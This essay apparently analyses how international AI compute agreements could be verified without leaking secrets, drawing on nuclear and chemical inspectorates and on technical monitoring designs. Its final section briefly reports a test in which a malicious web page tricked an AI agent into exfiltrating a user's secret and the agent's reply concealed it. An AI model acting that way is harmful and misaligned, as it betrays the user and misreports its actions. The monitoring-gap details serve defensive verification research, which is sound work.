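Better technology could let monitors learn more from less access, but Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that whether this solves the problem depends on who controls the technology and where it operates. A treaty that relies on a better satellite creates no new exposure, because the satellite was going to photograph the other country anyway. But if a tool works only with the other country's permission, that country has to know what the tool collects.

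Vaynman uses the term "demonstrable control" for a monitoring state's ability to prove the limits of what it can find out. Human inspectors offer little of it, because the host can confiscate their notes but can't check what they remember. Fixed cameras offer more, because both sides can agree on where they point and how sharp their pictures are. AI analysis offers very little, because the monitoring state would have to reveal how its system works to prove what it can't find out, and even the system's designers may not fully understand it.

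Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and a jointly run secretariat would check chip records against other evidence. The agreement would only give each side warning, without requiring either to stop building AI, so Daley thinks it is worth considering even while the two countries compete.

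Software good at spotting an undeclared run would also be good at extracting other secrets from the same records. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, especially if an analyst combines the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. The monitored state also has to consider that its rival can store the records and analyse them again later with better models.

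In Daley's account, a state that fears such inferences hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents cite that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and increases the original fear of spying. A more capable monitor can therefore make agreement harder.

Suppose that inspections in the invented example begin with the small leak in the bottom row of the table, where any detection rate above 65% supports a deal. If new software made the same records ten times as useful in a conflict, the two states would move to the top row and the deal would fail. If the software instead raised detection without adding to the leak, it would help. The loop is therefore possible but not inevitable, and which effect grows faster will depend on the records. The power-trace experiments are somewhat encouraging, since researchers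 could discard nearly all of their samples and still recognise training. They are less reassuring about timing, because a record can't prove when a run took place without revealing it.

Daley proposes a requirement called filterability, meaning that the answer about compliance should be separable from everything else, both technically and institutionally. The monitored state should also be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Before signing, the parties would test how much a system reveals when someone asks it many questions or combines its answers with other data. Daley cites research that reduced leakage in six narrowly defined tasks, but calls it a conjecture that this could work against a determined state. Even perfect filters would apply only to the agreed channels, and each side's intelligence services would keep watching by other means.

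Coe and Vaynman write that a trusted third party could in principle remove the trade-off altogether, because it could go anywhere and report only whether the state was complying. In practice, the state must trust the third party to keep spies out, and the United States reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq for espionage.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful than Daley and expects research and policy to reduce the costs and security concerns in the near future. The main disagreement is about how much time is available. Scientists spent two decades jointly testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before negotiators built them into a treaty, and Daley doubts there will be nearly as much time for AI.

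### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Private companies own many of the clusters that a treaty would cover. A developer's training methods are among its most valuable assets, and if an inspector passed them to a foreign competitor, the developer would bear the loss while its government enjoyed the benefits of the treaty. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, private ownership should help, because a civilian factory contains fewer military secrets than an army base, but their model treats each state as a single player and so leaves out this conflict between company and government. A government could compensate its companies or overrule them, but either would take political effort. It would also have to keep up with them, and Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading laboratories can change global security faster than states can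 write rules.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would make military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Firms might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from large markets. The cartel would reduce the need for inspections, but a state that wanted to cheat could leave off the watermark.

An AI model is also much easier to steal than a missile, because anyone who copies its weights has the finished product, whereas a spy who photographs a missile factory still has to build one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accordingly defines confidentiality mainly as protecting models, data and code from theft. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, an inspection that exposed the weights could raise A's strength all at once. Compute records don't contain weights, which is a strong argument for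 limiting monitoring to chip counts and running times.

Copying also makes late detection less useful. If a monitor discovers a forbidden run after it ends, the developer may already have copies of the AI system in several places. In the model, everyone knows when B has succeeded in arming, because B gains by showing its new strength. But a state with a powerful AI system might prefer to use it quietly, for instance to find weaknesses in foreign networks. Monitoring would therefore have to raise an alarm during the run, which would require nearly live records, the kind most useful to a competitor.

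Both sides in the model gain by giving up weapons because weapons cost money and earn nothing, whereas a training run can pay for itself. If B expects to profit from the run regardless of any military gain, k is in effect negative, so B is more tempted to cheat and a ban saves it nothing. Daley's agreement avoids much of this problem because it requires only a declaration. But it doesn't solve the problem that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute, so a run below the threshold may eventually produce what the threshold was meant to catch.

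The hardest question is how long a lead in AI lasts. If rivals catch up within months, both sides benefit from knowing what the other is doing, because neither has to prepare for every rumour. If a lead can become permanent, the leading country has little reason to give its rival warning, even though the rival has good reason to ask for it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control for AI, argues that China is behind in models and hardware and would gain from slowing everyone else down. In the collection on artificial general intelligence, James Fearon argues that even a very large lead would not let a state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, winning the race is worth less than many people in it believe.

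Whether a state accepts monitoring depends more on what its government believes than on whether that belief is correct. A leading state that expects a permanent advantage will refuse monitoring even if the monitoring itself leaks nothing, because it most wants to hide how close it is to winning, and a truthful declaration of its next training run may reveal that.

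## How international inspectorates guard the secrets they see

A state that would never admit a rival's inspectors may admit inspectors from an international body if it trusts that body to keep what they see secret. No such body exists for compute, so the best evidence of how one might leak comes from the inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons, the UN's inspections of Iraq, and a failed attempt to create an inspectorate for biological weapons.

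### Iraq: people and equipment on loan

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors and technicians from governments. More than 40 countries were helping it by January 1999, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

From 1993, UNSCOM installed video cameras at Iraqi weapons plants and research sites, eventually covering more than 300. Inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when Iraq agreed to let UNSCOM send the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the stations to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi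 commanders and their troops. These signals are hard to intercept from aircraft and satellites because they travel in narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop.

The messages had little to do with banned weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no "interest in the troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi army corps. The engineer who designed the relays told UNSCOM little about his work and repeatedly clashed over this with its director of operations, a US Air Force colonel. Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

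The evidence for the hidden antennas comes from anonymous US government employees and documents describing a classified operation. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that the White House would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, thought the story could not be true because Iraqi technicians constantly took the relays apart and would have noticed anything odd. His successor, Richard Butler, had denied in January that UNSCOM facilitated spying. After learning of the new allegations, he reportedly told an associate that if they were true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers".

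The US government confirmed a separate eavesdropping operation. In 1996 and 1997, UNSCOM inspectors used commercial scanners to record the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's security forces, who were hiding weapons programmes from them. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that UNSCOM's leaders knew about this and that analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States worked on the recordings. American officials called the intelligence that Washington gained a by-product of the inspectors' work, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999). One official said that Americans on the teams worked only for UNSCOM, but admitted that their government debriefed them afterwards.

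An article carried by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999) accused France and Russia of using inspectors as spies too, while they sought business with Iraq. If true, this is a rare example of commercial motives corrupting an arms inspectorate.

US officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting arms control, but thought the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery unlikely. But several people outside the operation came close to discovering it. UNSCOM technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals when American spy planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters, and Britain intercepted the agent's message to Tehran. A government that spies through an inspectorate may therefore alert other governments to the spying.

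#### The effect on cooperation

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let it back. The newspaper reports came after it had left, so they did not cause Iraq to expel the inspectors. But Iraq had suspected spying for years. Coe and Vaynman cite captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to presidential palaces or to sites of the security office that both concealed weapons programmes and protected Saddam.

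American officials generally took Iraq's obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. In Coe and Vaynman's account, this contributed to the 2003 war. A compute inspectorate could make the same mistake. If a government closes one hall of a data centre to inspectors, they cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the hall contains a forbidden training run or an intelligence agency's ordinary computers.

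In early 1999 the Arms Control Association wrote that the reports of spying might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. According to the association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN panel then recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts lent by governments. UNSCOM's successor hired its inspectors as UN staff, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. These reforms were sensible, but changing who employed the inspectors would not alone have stopped the hidden antennas, because UNSCOM had also let a government supply and maintain its equipment.

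### Nuclear plants and Iran's complaints

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. Its safeguards rules of the 1960s already required it to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). It may request only the information it needs to review a plant's design. Specific findings may go only to its governing board and to staff who need them for their work. The board can publish summary lists of the items under safeguards, but needs the consent of every state directly concerned to publish more.

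The IAEA's agreements with Iran go further. Iran quoted them at length in a complaint that the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). If Iran considers a design document especially sensitive, it can make inspectors read it in Iran and leave it there. Iran can also ask for managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits, to protect commercial information. Agency staff may not pass what they learn to any government without authorisation or use it for private gain, even after they leave the agency.

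Companies can also ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for special treatment of sensitive information due to go to the IAEA. They must identify the document and give full reasons, and the NRC weighs their competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate.

The nuclear site most like a frontier AI cluster is probably a plant that enriches uranium with centrifuges. Only a few companies could build these machines, they competed for the same customers, and a stolen design could help a country make a bomb. In 1983 six countries with the technology agreed on a way to inspect such plants. Inspectors work mostly outside the centrifuge halls, but may enter them at short notice a limited number of times a year. They look for changes to the pipes that would let the plant make weapons-grade uranium, and they don't need to see inside a centrifuge to do this. A compute inspector could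 likewise examine how chips are connected without reading the code that runs on them.

#### What Iran says leaked

Iran has accused the IAEA of leaks for two decades. Its best-supported complaint is that confidential reports reach the press. In 2005 it protested that Western media had obtained such reports before the board had met to discuss them. Reports still reach the press, and the Associated Press has seen and described one on Iran that the IAEA had circulated confidentially to member states. Iran threatened legal action over another leak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*.

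It is rarely clear who passes these reports to journalists. The agency sends them to the 35 states on its board and to its other members, so well over a hundred governments could leak them. Better discipline among inspectors wouldn't prevent those leaks. Iran also objects to how much detail the reports contain, but the board can't judge a dispute without facts.

Iran has protested public remarks by the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, about the location of Iranian nuclear material, according to IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*. The safeguards agreement lets the agency give specific information to its board, but makes no such exception for press conferences. Whether Grossi broke the rules would therefore depend largely on whether his remarks revealed anything not already public.

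Iran's most serious accusation is that the agency helped Israel attack Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Grossi called this "lies" and said the sites' locations were public knowledge, according to The Jerusalem Post, which also reported that Iran has released material, possibly obtained by hacking, to discredit him. Iran also claims that Israel monitored the agency (Channel 8, *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*). In September 2026, Iran's state news agency repeated the charge that earlier breaches of confidentiality had enabled sabotage (IRNA, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*).

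No public evidence confirms that the IAEA gave Israel targeting information. Grossi's reply is convincing about the locations of the main plants, but it doesn't rule out that someone stole more detailed information from the agency's computers. In 2012 hackers posted experts' contact details taken from an old IAEA server, though the agency's head at the time did not believe that inspection data had leaked.

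Since the attacks, Iran has used the accusation to justify keeping inspectors out, saying the agency would pass classified information to the attackers, according to The Jerusalem Post. In June 2026, after an interim deal between the United States and Iran, Grossi said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but an Iranian diplomat said this would happen only after a final deal, according to the Associated Press' *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (2026). By September, Iran had given the agency no information on its declared nuclear material and no access to its sites, according to Kamiar's *IAEA says Iran blocking nuclear inspectors as Hormuz threats mount* (2026).

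Iran would have had other reasons to refuse, since two countries had just bombed it and it can use access to its uranium in negotiations. But the agency can't easily disprove the accusation, because it would have to show that nobody who knew the secrets ever passed them on. If someone sabotages a large data centre after an inspection, a compute inspectorate will face the same problem.

### Chemical plants

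Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, visit privately owned factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. They do so because ordinary chemical companies make or use some of the ingredients of poison gas. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* covers the handling of information, staff conduct, the protection of sensitive sites during inspections, and breaches.

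The OPCW classifies confidential information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, depending on how much harm disclosure would do. It must, as far as possible, store information in a form that does not identify the plant. Inspectors should take away only what they need. Every employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW must give a state 30 days' notice before clearing anyone to see confidential information about activities there. States can also reject individual inspectors in advance.

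The treaty does, however, entitle its members to see one another's declarations, so that they can judge for themselves whether everyone is complying. A compute treaty with the same rule would show each government its rivals' declared training runs even if nothing leaked.

The most intrusive procedure is a challenge inspection, in which one member demands a short-notice search of a site in another. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking for substances the treaty lists, and ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random. If it restricts access, it must try to prove its compliance another way. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so these protections have been tested only in practice runs. Some would also be useless in a data centre, because inspectors would need to check the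 same computers that the host would want to log off.

Routine inspections have a much longer record. The OPCW has carried out thousands at industrial sites, and there is no well-known case of a competitor obtaining a company's secrets through one. That is encouraging, although a company might not notice a leak or might prefer not to publicise it. The main American chemical trade association supported the treaty after helping negotiators work out how to inspect plants without exposing their processes. Inspectors mostly need to know whether certain chemicals are present and whether the quantities match the declaration. They can usually check this without learning how a company makes its products more cheaply than its competitors.

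The United States added protections of its own. The Senate required that no sample taken in the country go to a foreign laboratory. A 1998 law also lets companies seek damages from the US government if inspectors disclose their confidential business information. The law compensates companies without making inspections less effective, but the ban on exporting samples makes it harder for other countries to trust the results, and they can demand the same exemption.

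The OPCW's known security failures have involved other kinds of information. In 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents outside its headquarters with equipment for hacking its wireless network. The next year, internal documents from its investigation of a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public, and an inquiry concluded that two former officials had broken confidentiality rules.

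If a breach leads to a dispute between a state and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a special commission can hear it. No state is publicly known to have brought a case. The OPCW's head can discipline staff and, for serious breaches, waive their immunity from prosecution. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex protects the OPCW from liability for its employees' breaches, so a company whose secret leaked would have to seek compensation from someone else.

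### The biological weapons protocol

Governments tried and failed to create a similar system for the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed because they depended on consensus.

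The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against random visits. A company's strain of microbe can be one of its most valuable assets, and a visitor who took a few living cells could grow more.

Commercial secrecy was only one of several American objections. The government also argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a small weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory. It worried that the protocol would expose American defences against biological attack and weaken export controls. Supporters replied that the draft protected companies by letting the host largely decide what visitors saw during routine visits, but this concession helped opponents argue that the visits would achieve little. It is hard to say whether the protocol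 would have survived if commercial secrecy had been the only objection.

A compute inspectorate would resemble the chemical weapons inspectorate if it only counted chips and checked running times. If it also examined models, it would face the same difficulty as the biological weapons protocol, because model weights, like microbes, are easy to copy.

### When secrecy makes states share more

Secrecy can also help an inspectorate get information. Inspectors often need tips from governments to find hidden sites, but Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that governments often withhold such tips for fear of revealing how they got them. In the 1990s Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, and Serbian leaders then destroyed the graves and scattered the evidence.

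A government faces what Carnegie and Carson call a disclosure dilemma when it would gain from exposing someone else's violation but would suffer if others changed their behaviour in response to the evidence. Companies can face the same problem. In a dispute over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' costs, saying that disclosure would put them at a disadvantage. Removing the sensitive details rarely helps, because the remaining claim may be too vague to act on, and others will suspect the government of manipulating them.

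An international body can act as what Carnegie and Carson call a bank vault. It receives the full evidence in confidence, has its own experts check it, and publishes only the conclusions. This works only if states trust its security and its judgement. After the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia introduced rules to protect sensitive intelligence, it obtained important American intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson's data suggest that almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information.

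The evidence most relevant to compute is about the IAEA. *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson 2020) uses new data on intelligence given to the agency and examines every known proliferation case. It finds that better protection of intelligence led states to share more of it and was followed by fewer suspected nuclear facilities. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) makes the same general argument. The effect on sharing is easier to believe than the effect on facilities, because the agency's reforms to protect intelligence followed the end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, and those events could themselves have discouraged proliferation.

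Even when the system is secure, states have little reason to report their own violations or those of their allies, so they mostly inform on rivals. A compute inspectorate that relied on American intelligence might therefore investigate Chinese clusters much more often than American ones. It could partly correct for this by choosing many inspections at random. Random inspections would also protect sources, because a host could not be sure that a visit to an undeclared building had followed a tip.

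Officials told Carnegie and Carson that the bodies they studied rarely leaked sensitive information, although these officials had an interest in defending their own organisations. They credited a culture of secrecy, small groups of authorised readers and narrow responsibilities. One interviewee admitted that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to have access to some of his organisation's systems. Members still used the systems because most other governments couldn't get in. Keeping most governments out would offer little reassurance for a compute inspectorate, because those best able to break in would probably include the main competitors in AI.

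This research also concerns information that governments volunteer, usually about others. Carnegie and Carson note that states rarely let international bodies collect such sensitive information themselves, which is what a compute inspectorate would have to do. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) considers intelligence sharing critical to arms control despite the risks to both intelligence agencies and inspectorates. UNSCOM's experience suggests that a compute inspectorate should accept tips from governments but give them nothing in return beyond its official findings.

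### Designing a compute inspectorate

#### Who goes in, and with what equipment

A compute inspectorate should employ its own inspectors and refuse staff on loan, even though loans would bring in scarce experts quickly. Long contracts and good pensions would make inspectors less dependent on a future job with their own government or an AI company. The rules should also forbid governments from debriefing inspectors, although this would be very hard to enforce.

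Host countries should be able to reject some inspectors by name, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But if the United States and China each rejected every inspector from the other country and its allies, few qualified people would be left. A treaty could limit rejections to a fixed share of the proposed inspectors.

Equipment needs as much attention as people. The inspectorate could bring two identical instruments and let the host choose one to take apart, while inspectors used the other. An instrument with a hidden transmitter would then have an even chance of being the one taken apart. This may not be enough, since the Iraqis reportedly took the relay stations apart many times without finding the antennas, if they existed.

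#### What leaves the site

Inspectors need to take away less information than they see. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, and the inspectorate wants to know whether at least 99% of them are where they should be. Inspectors could check 300 chosen at random. If 1% were missing, the probability that all 300 would be present is about

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so the sample would reveal the problem 95% of the time. The inspectors would leave with at most 300 serial numbers instead of 100,000. A sample of declared chips would not reveal a hidden cluster elsewhere, though, so inspectors would still need other evidence for that.

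The inspectorate could adapt the IAEA's rule on reading sensitive documents in Iran by keeping detailed evidence in a sealed on-site safe that neither side can open alone.

| Evidence | Purpose | Where it could stay |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the chip count | Tells members whether the declaration was correct | Inspectorate's headquarters |
| Serial numbers in the sample | Comparison with the chip maker's records | Headquarters, until the comparison is finished |
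| Photographs of racks and cables | Settling a later dispute | Sealed safe at the site |
| Detailed power logs | Checking when training took place | Sealed safe at the site |
| Code, training data and weights | Not needed to count chips or running time | With the developer |

The host should review everything inspectors want to take away so that it can object to irrelevant details, but it should not be able to delete evidence of a violation. If the two sides disagree, the item could go into the safe until an independent party decides.

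#### How long to keep it

The IAEA's older rules require states to keep their nuclear records for at least two years so that inspectors can examine them. A compute treaty needs a similar rule for developers, along with a limit on how long the inspectorate may keep copies, to reduce the risk of leaks. The developer could keep the full records for several years, and the inspectorate could delete its copies once it had settled any questions about an inspection.

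Deleting old data can destroy useful evidence. For example, a chip count from two years ago might help show that someone has since moved 5,000 chips to a secret site. Hash commitments would expose any change to the developer's own old records, but could not restore records the developer had destroyed.

#### Who hears complaints

A dispute panel should accept complaints directly from companies, because a government might not want to upset a treaty partner over one developer's loss. It would also need to work quickly, because if someone leaked the start date of a training run, a ruling a year later would be too late to protect the product launch. The panel could have the power to suspend an inspector's access within days while it investigated.

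Its members would need to see who had opened each file, so the inspectorate should keep access logs from the start.

#### What happens after a leak

The inspectorate could dismiss a leaker and waive their immunity, but the decision to prosecute would often fall to the leaker's home country. If an American inspector told the US government about a Chinese developer's plans, an American prosecutor would have little reason to bring charges. Penalties should therefore also apply to states that use the information. A state could lose its right to nominate inspectors for several years, or forfeit a deposit to the injured company.

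Suspending inspections in the injured state would be a riskier penalty. It would deter spying, but a government that wanted to hide something could falsely claim a leak to get rid of inspectors. The panel should have to confirm a breach before any suspension, and inspections should continue with different staff while it decides.

#### Rivals in the same race

Chemical inspectors also come from countries whose companies compete with the plants they visit. Secrets about compute are harder to guard because only a few developers compete at the frontier and their governments see their success as a matter of national power. A government that learned when a foreign developer would finish its next training run could use the date for its own planning and pass it to a domestic developer. By contrast, the military traffic that Americans allegedly intercepted in Iraq was of little use to American companies.

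The inspectorate could recruit mainly from countries without frontier developers, since people can learn to count chips and check seals without having trained a large model. Judging whether a developer has disguised a training run takes rarer skills, and many people with those skills have worked for a competing company. The inspectorate could keep those experts at headquarters and show them only the evidence in dispute, without the developer's name.

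Removing names protects chemical plants better than it would protect frontier clusters, because there are thousands of chemical plants and few frontier clusters. An expert who saw a power trace from 100,000 chips might guess the owner within minutes. To prevent this, the inspectorate would also have to remove the size and date of the run, but sometimes it needs the expert to check those facts.

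## Technical ways to verify compliance while revealing less

An expert who studies a power trace will remember it, but a machine can do the same check, report the result and erase everything else, as long as both sides can be sure of what the machine does. Nuclear arms control has the longest experience with such machines, and the designers of checks for AI clusters borrow from it.

### The information barrier

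Suppose an inspector wants to confirm that a closed container holds a nuclear warhead. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its readings would also reveal much about the weapon's design. An information barrier prevents this by sealing the readings inside a device, where a small computer compares them with an agreed standard. The inspector sees only "pass" or "fail".

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes two such devices. CIVET ran jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. TRIS used custom electronics to perform a single operation on a compressed radiation reading.

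The host fears that a verification device will store or transmit what it measures, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to pass anything. According to Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Checking an AI cluster is much harder than checking a radiation reading, because the device may have to repeat part of a language model's computation. Cankaya therefore proposes that each side bring its own device instead of relying on one that both trust.

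### Fingerprints of a cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that records what goes in and out of a cluster, and Cankaya's working paper adds a way to check the record. In both papers, the prover is the party that runs the cluster and the verifier is the party that checks it. The working paper assumes a worst case in which each is a government acting together with all its companies, the prover wants to cheat, and the verifier wants to steal the prover's models.

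The results of a hidden training run are of little use until they leave the cluster. The design therefore encloses the chips, in units that could be as small as a few hundred, so that data can get in or out only through monitored cables. Recording takes four steps:

1. A device called an active warden cleans the traffic. It overwrites the free fields in each packet's header, where someone could hide a message, and sends the packets on at fixed times.
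2. A network tap computes a hash of each group of packets. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the data changes the string completely, and nobody can work back from the string to the data.
3. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier through an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the prover the same signal, so the prover can compute the hashes independently and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
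4. The prover keeps the original data, or whatever it needs to reproduce the data exactly, and writes a manifest stating what each stretch of traffic was.

Each hash commits the prover to the data behind it. If the verifier asks for that data a year later, the prover can't substitute more innocent-looking data, because the substitute would have a different hash.

The warden fills some of the overwritten fields with random numbers. Neither side would accept numbers chosen by the other, so the two sides generate them jointly. Each commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the warden combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

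Hashes hide what the traffic contained, but a verifier can still count them. If the tap makes each hash from a fixed number of packets, a busy day will produce more hashes than a quiet one, and a few months of counts would show when the cluster was serving customers. The prover could hide this by padding the traffic with dummy data to a constant rate. The manifest could reveal more than the counts, since Cankaya's example labels one range of hashes as a reply to a user and the next as a file download. The prover may keep these labels to itself, but the verifier could then aim its questions less precisely.

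The design also requires the prover to archive the data behind every hash for as long as the agreement allows questions about it. This archive may include customers' conversations that the prover would otherwise have deleted. It stays on the prover's premises, so a break-in at the verifier would yield only hashes, but a thief who broke into the prover's network would find more data than before.

### Re-running a sample

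To check the record, the verifier picks a few hashes at random and asks the prover to account for them. The prover then sends the data behind those hashes into a sealed room inside its own data centre, so no confidential data leaves the site, even encrypted.

1. The verifier's list of hashes enters through a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction.
2. The prover supplies the matching data and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
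3. Three small clusters receive identical copies. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each checks that the data fits the hashes.
4. Each cluster repeats the computation and tests the result against the rules, for example that the model was on an approved list.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, a message in a format fixed in advance goes to both parties at once.

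If every check passes, the message only needs to contain the hashes that the verifier asked about. If the clusters find a violation, the message could identify the hashes of the suspicious data. A prover that can't produce the data fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different result, or the three clusters disagree, the parties have to investigate, because the cause could be cheating or a fault.

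Sampling keeps nearly all of the prover's data out of the room. If a share p of the records breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks will catch at least one violation is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

As with the sample of chip serial numbers, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding a violation present in 1% of the records, regardless of the cluster's size. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, so 300 checks would expose only one request in 57 million. For a violation present in 0.1% of the records, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance of finding it.

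The formula assumes that the clusters detect every violation they check. If they detected only half, 300 checks would catch the 1% violation 78% of the time. The checks are also poor at catching rare events, and would almost certainly miss a single forbidden request among 17 billion.

#### Getting the same answer twice

Re-computation works only if the second run matches the first. AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Reproducing a result exactly on the clusters requires knowing the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the prover divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment while a model answers users, so the prover would have to log it.

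A competitor would pay a lot for that list. Cankaya accepts that a little undetected traffic might leave the main cluster without doing much harm, but warns that even a few bits escaping from the sealed room could matter, because the room holds both the verifier's computers and the weights. The room can be as small as three racks, so the prover can guard it much more heavily than a whole data centre.

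Inexact replay also weakens the check. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the tolerance that current methods allow for rounding differences leaves about 0.1 bits per token unexplained. In a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, undeclared results could leave at about 40 megabits a second. This gap is a problem for the verifier but doesn't expose the prover's secrets. Cankaya and colleagues expect exact replay to close most of it, and note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes a large model's results repeatable.

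Fast AI chips are too complex for either side to trust fully, but they are needed in the room to repeat the prover's work. In Cankaya's solution, a small, simple device gives the fast chip the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so that a tampered chip can't copy it. The simple device then compares the chip's answer with the prover's.

#### What each side has to trust

| Party | Has to trust | Does not have to trust |
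|---|---|---|
| Prover | Its own computers; the guards on the sealed room; splitters and diodes that it can inspect | The verifier's taps and computers |
| Verifier | Its own taps and computers; the guards and sensors that watch for other ways out of the cluster | The prover's chips, software and labels |

The parts that both sides must accept are deliberately simple. The most basic kind of splitter is made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Either party could also remove a splitter at short notice and send it to a laboratory.

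Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues simulated the recording device in software, and it handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other people have built similar parts for other purposes. Germany's stock exchange operator, Deutsche Börse, uses 60 devices to tap and timestamp trading traffic for regulators, and researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into an active warden. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The working paper's target, which is still untested, is for the complete system to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

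### Confidential computing

Some cloud customers already use confidential computing to keep providers out of their data. It protects the data inside the chip that processes it. When the chip's protected area starts up, the hardware computes a hash of the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key built in by the manufacturer. A remote verifier can check the signature and compare the hash with that of a program whose code they have read. If the hashes match, the verifier knows which program is handling the data.

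A developer and a regulator could agree on a short program that reads the developer's private records and reports only whether a training run stayed under a limit. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a similar demonstration by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The participants inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without seeing each other's data. Harack thinks developers and regulators could already apply this approach at scale.

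Knowing which program is running doesn't stop that program from sending secrets out. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) presents a system that must record the contents, recipient and purpose of every disclosure before making it. In one test, a malicious web page tricked an AI agent into sending out a user's secret. The agent's reply to the user didn't mention this, but the log contained the full message. With logging, a set of agent tasks took 0.44% longer on an H100. A monitored developer could use the same kind of log to see exactly what a regulator had taken.

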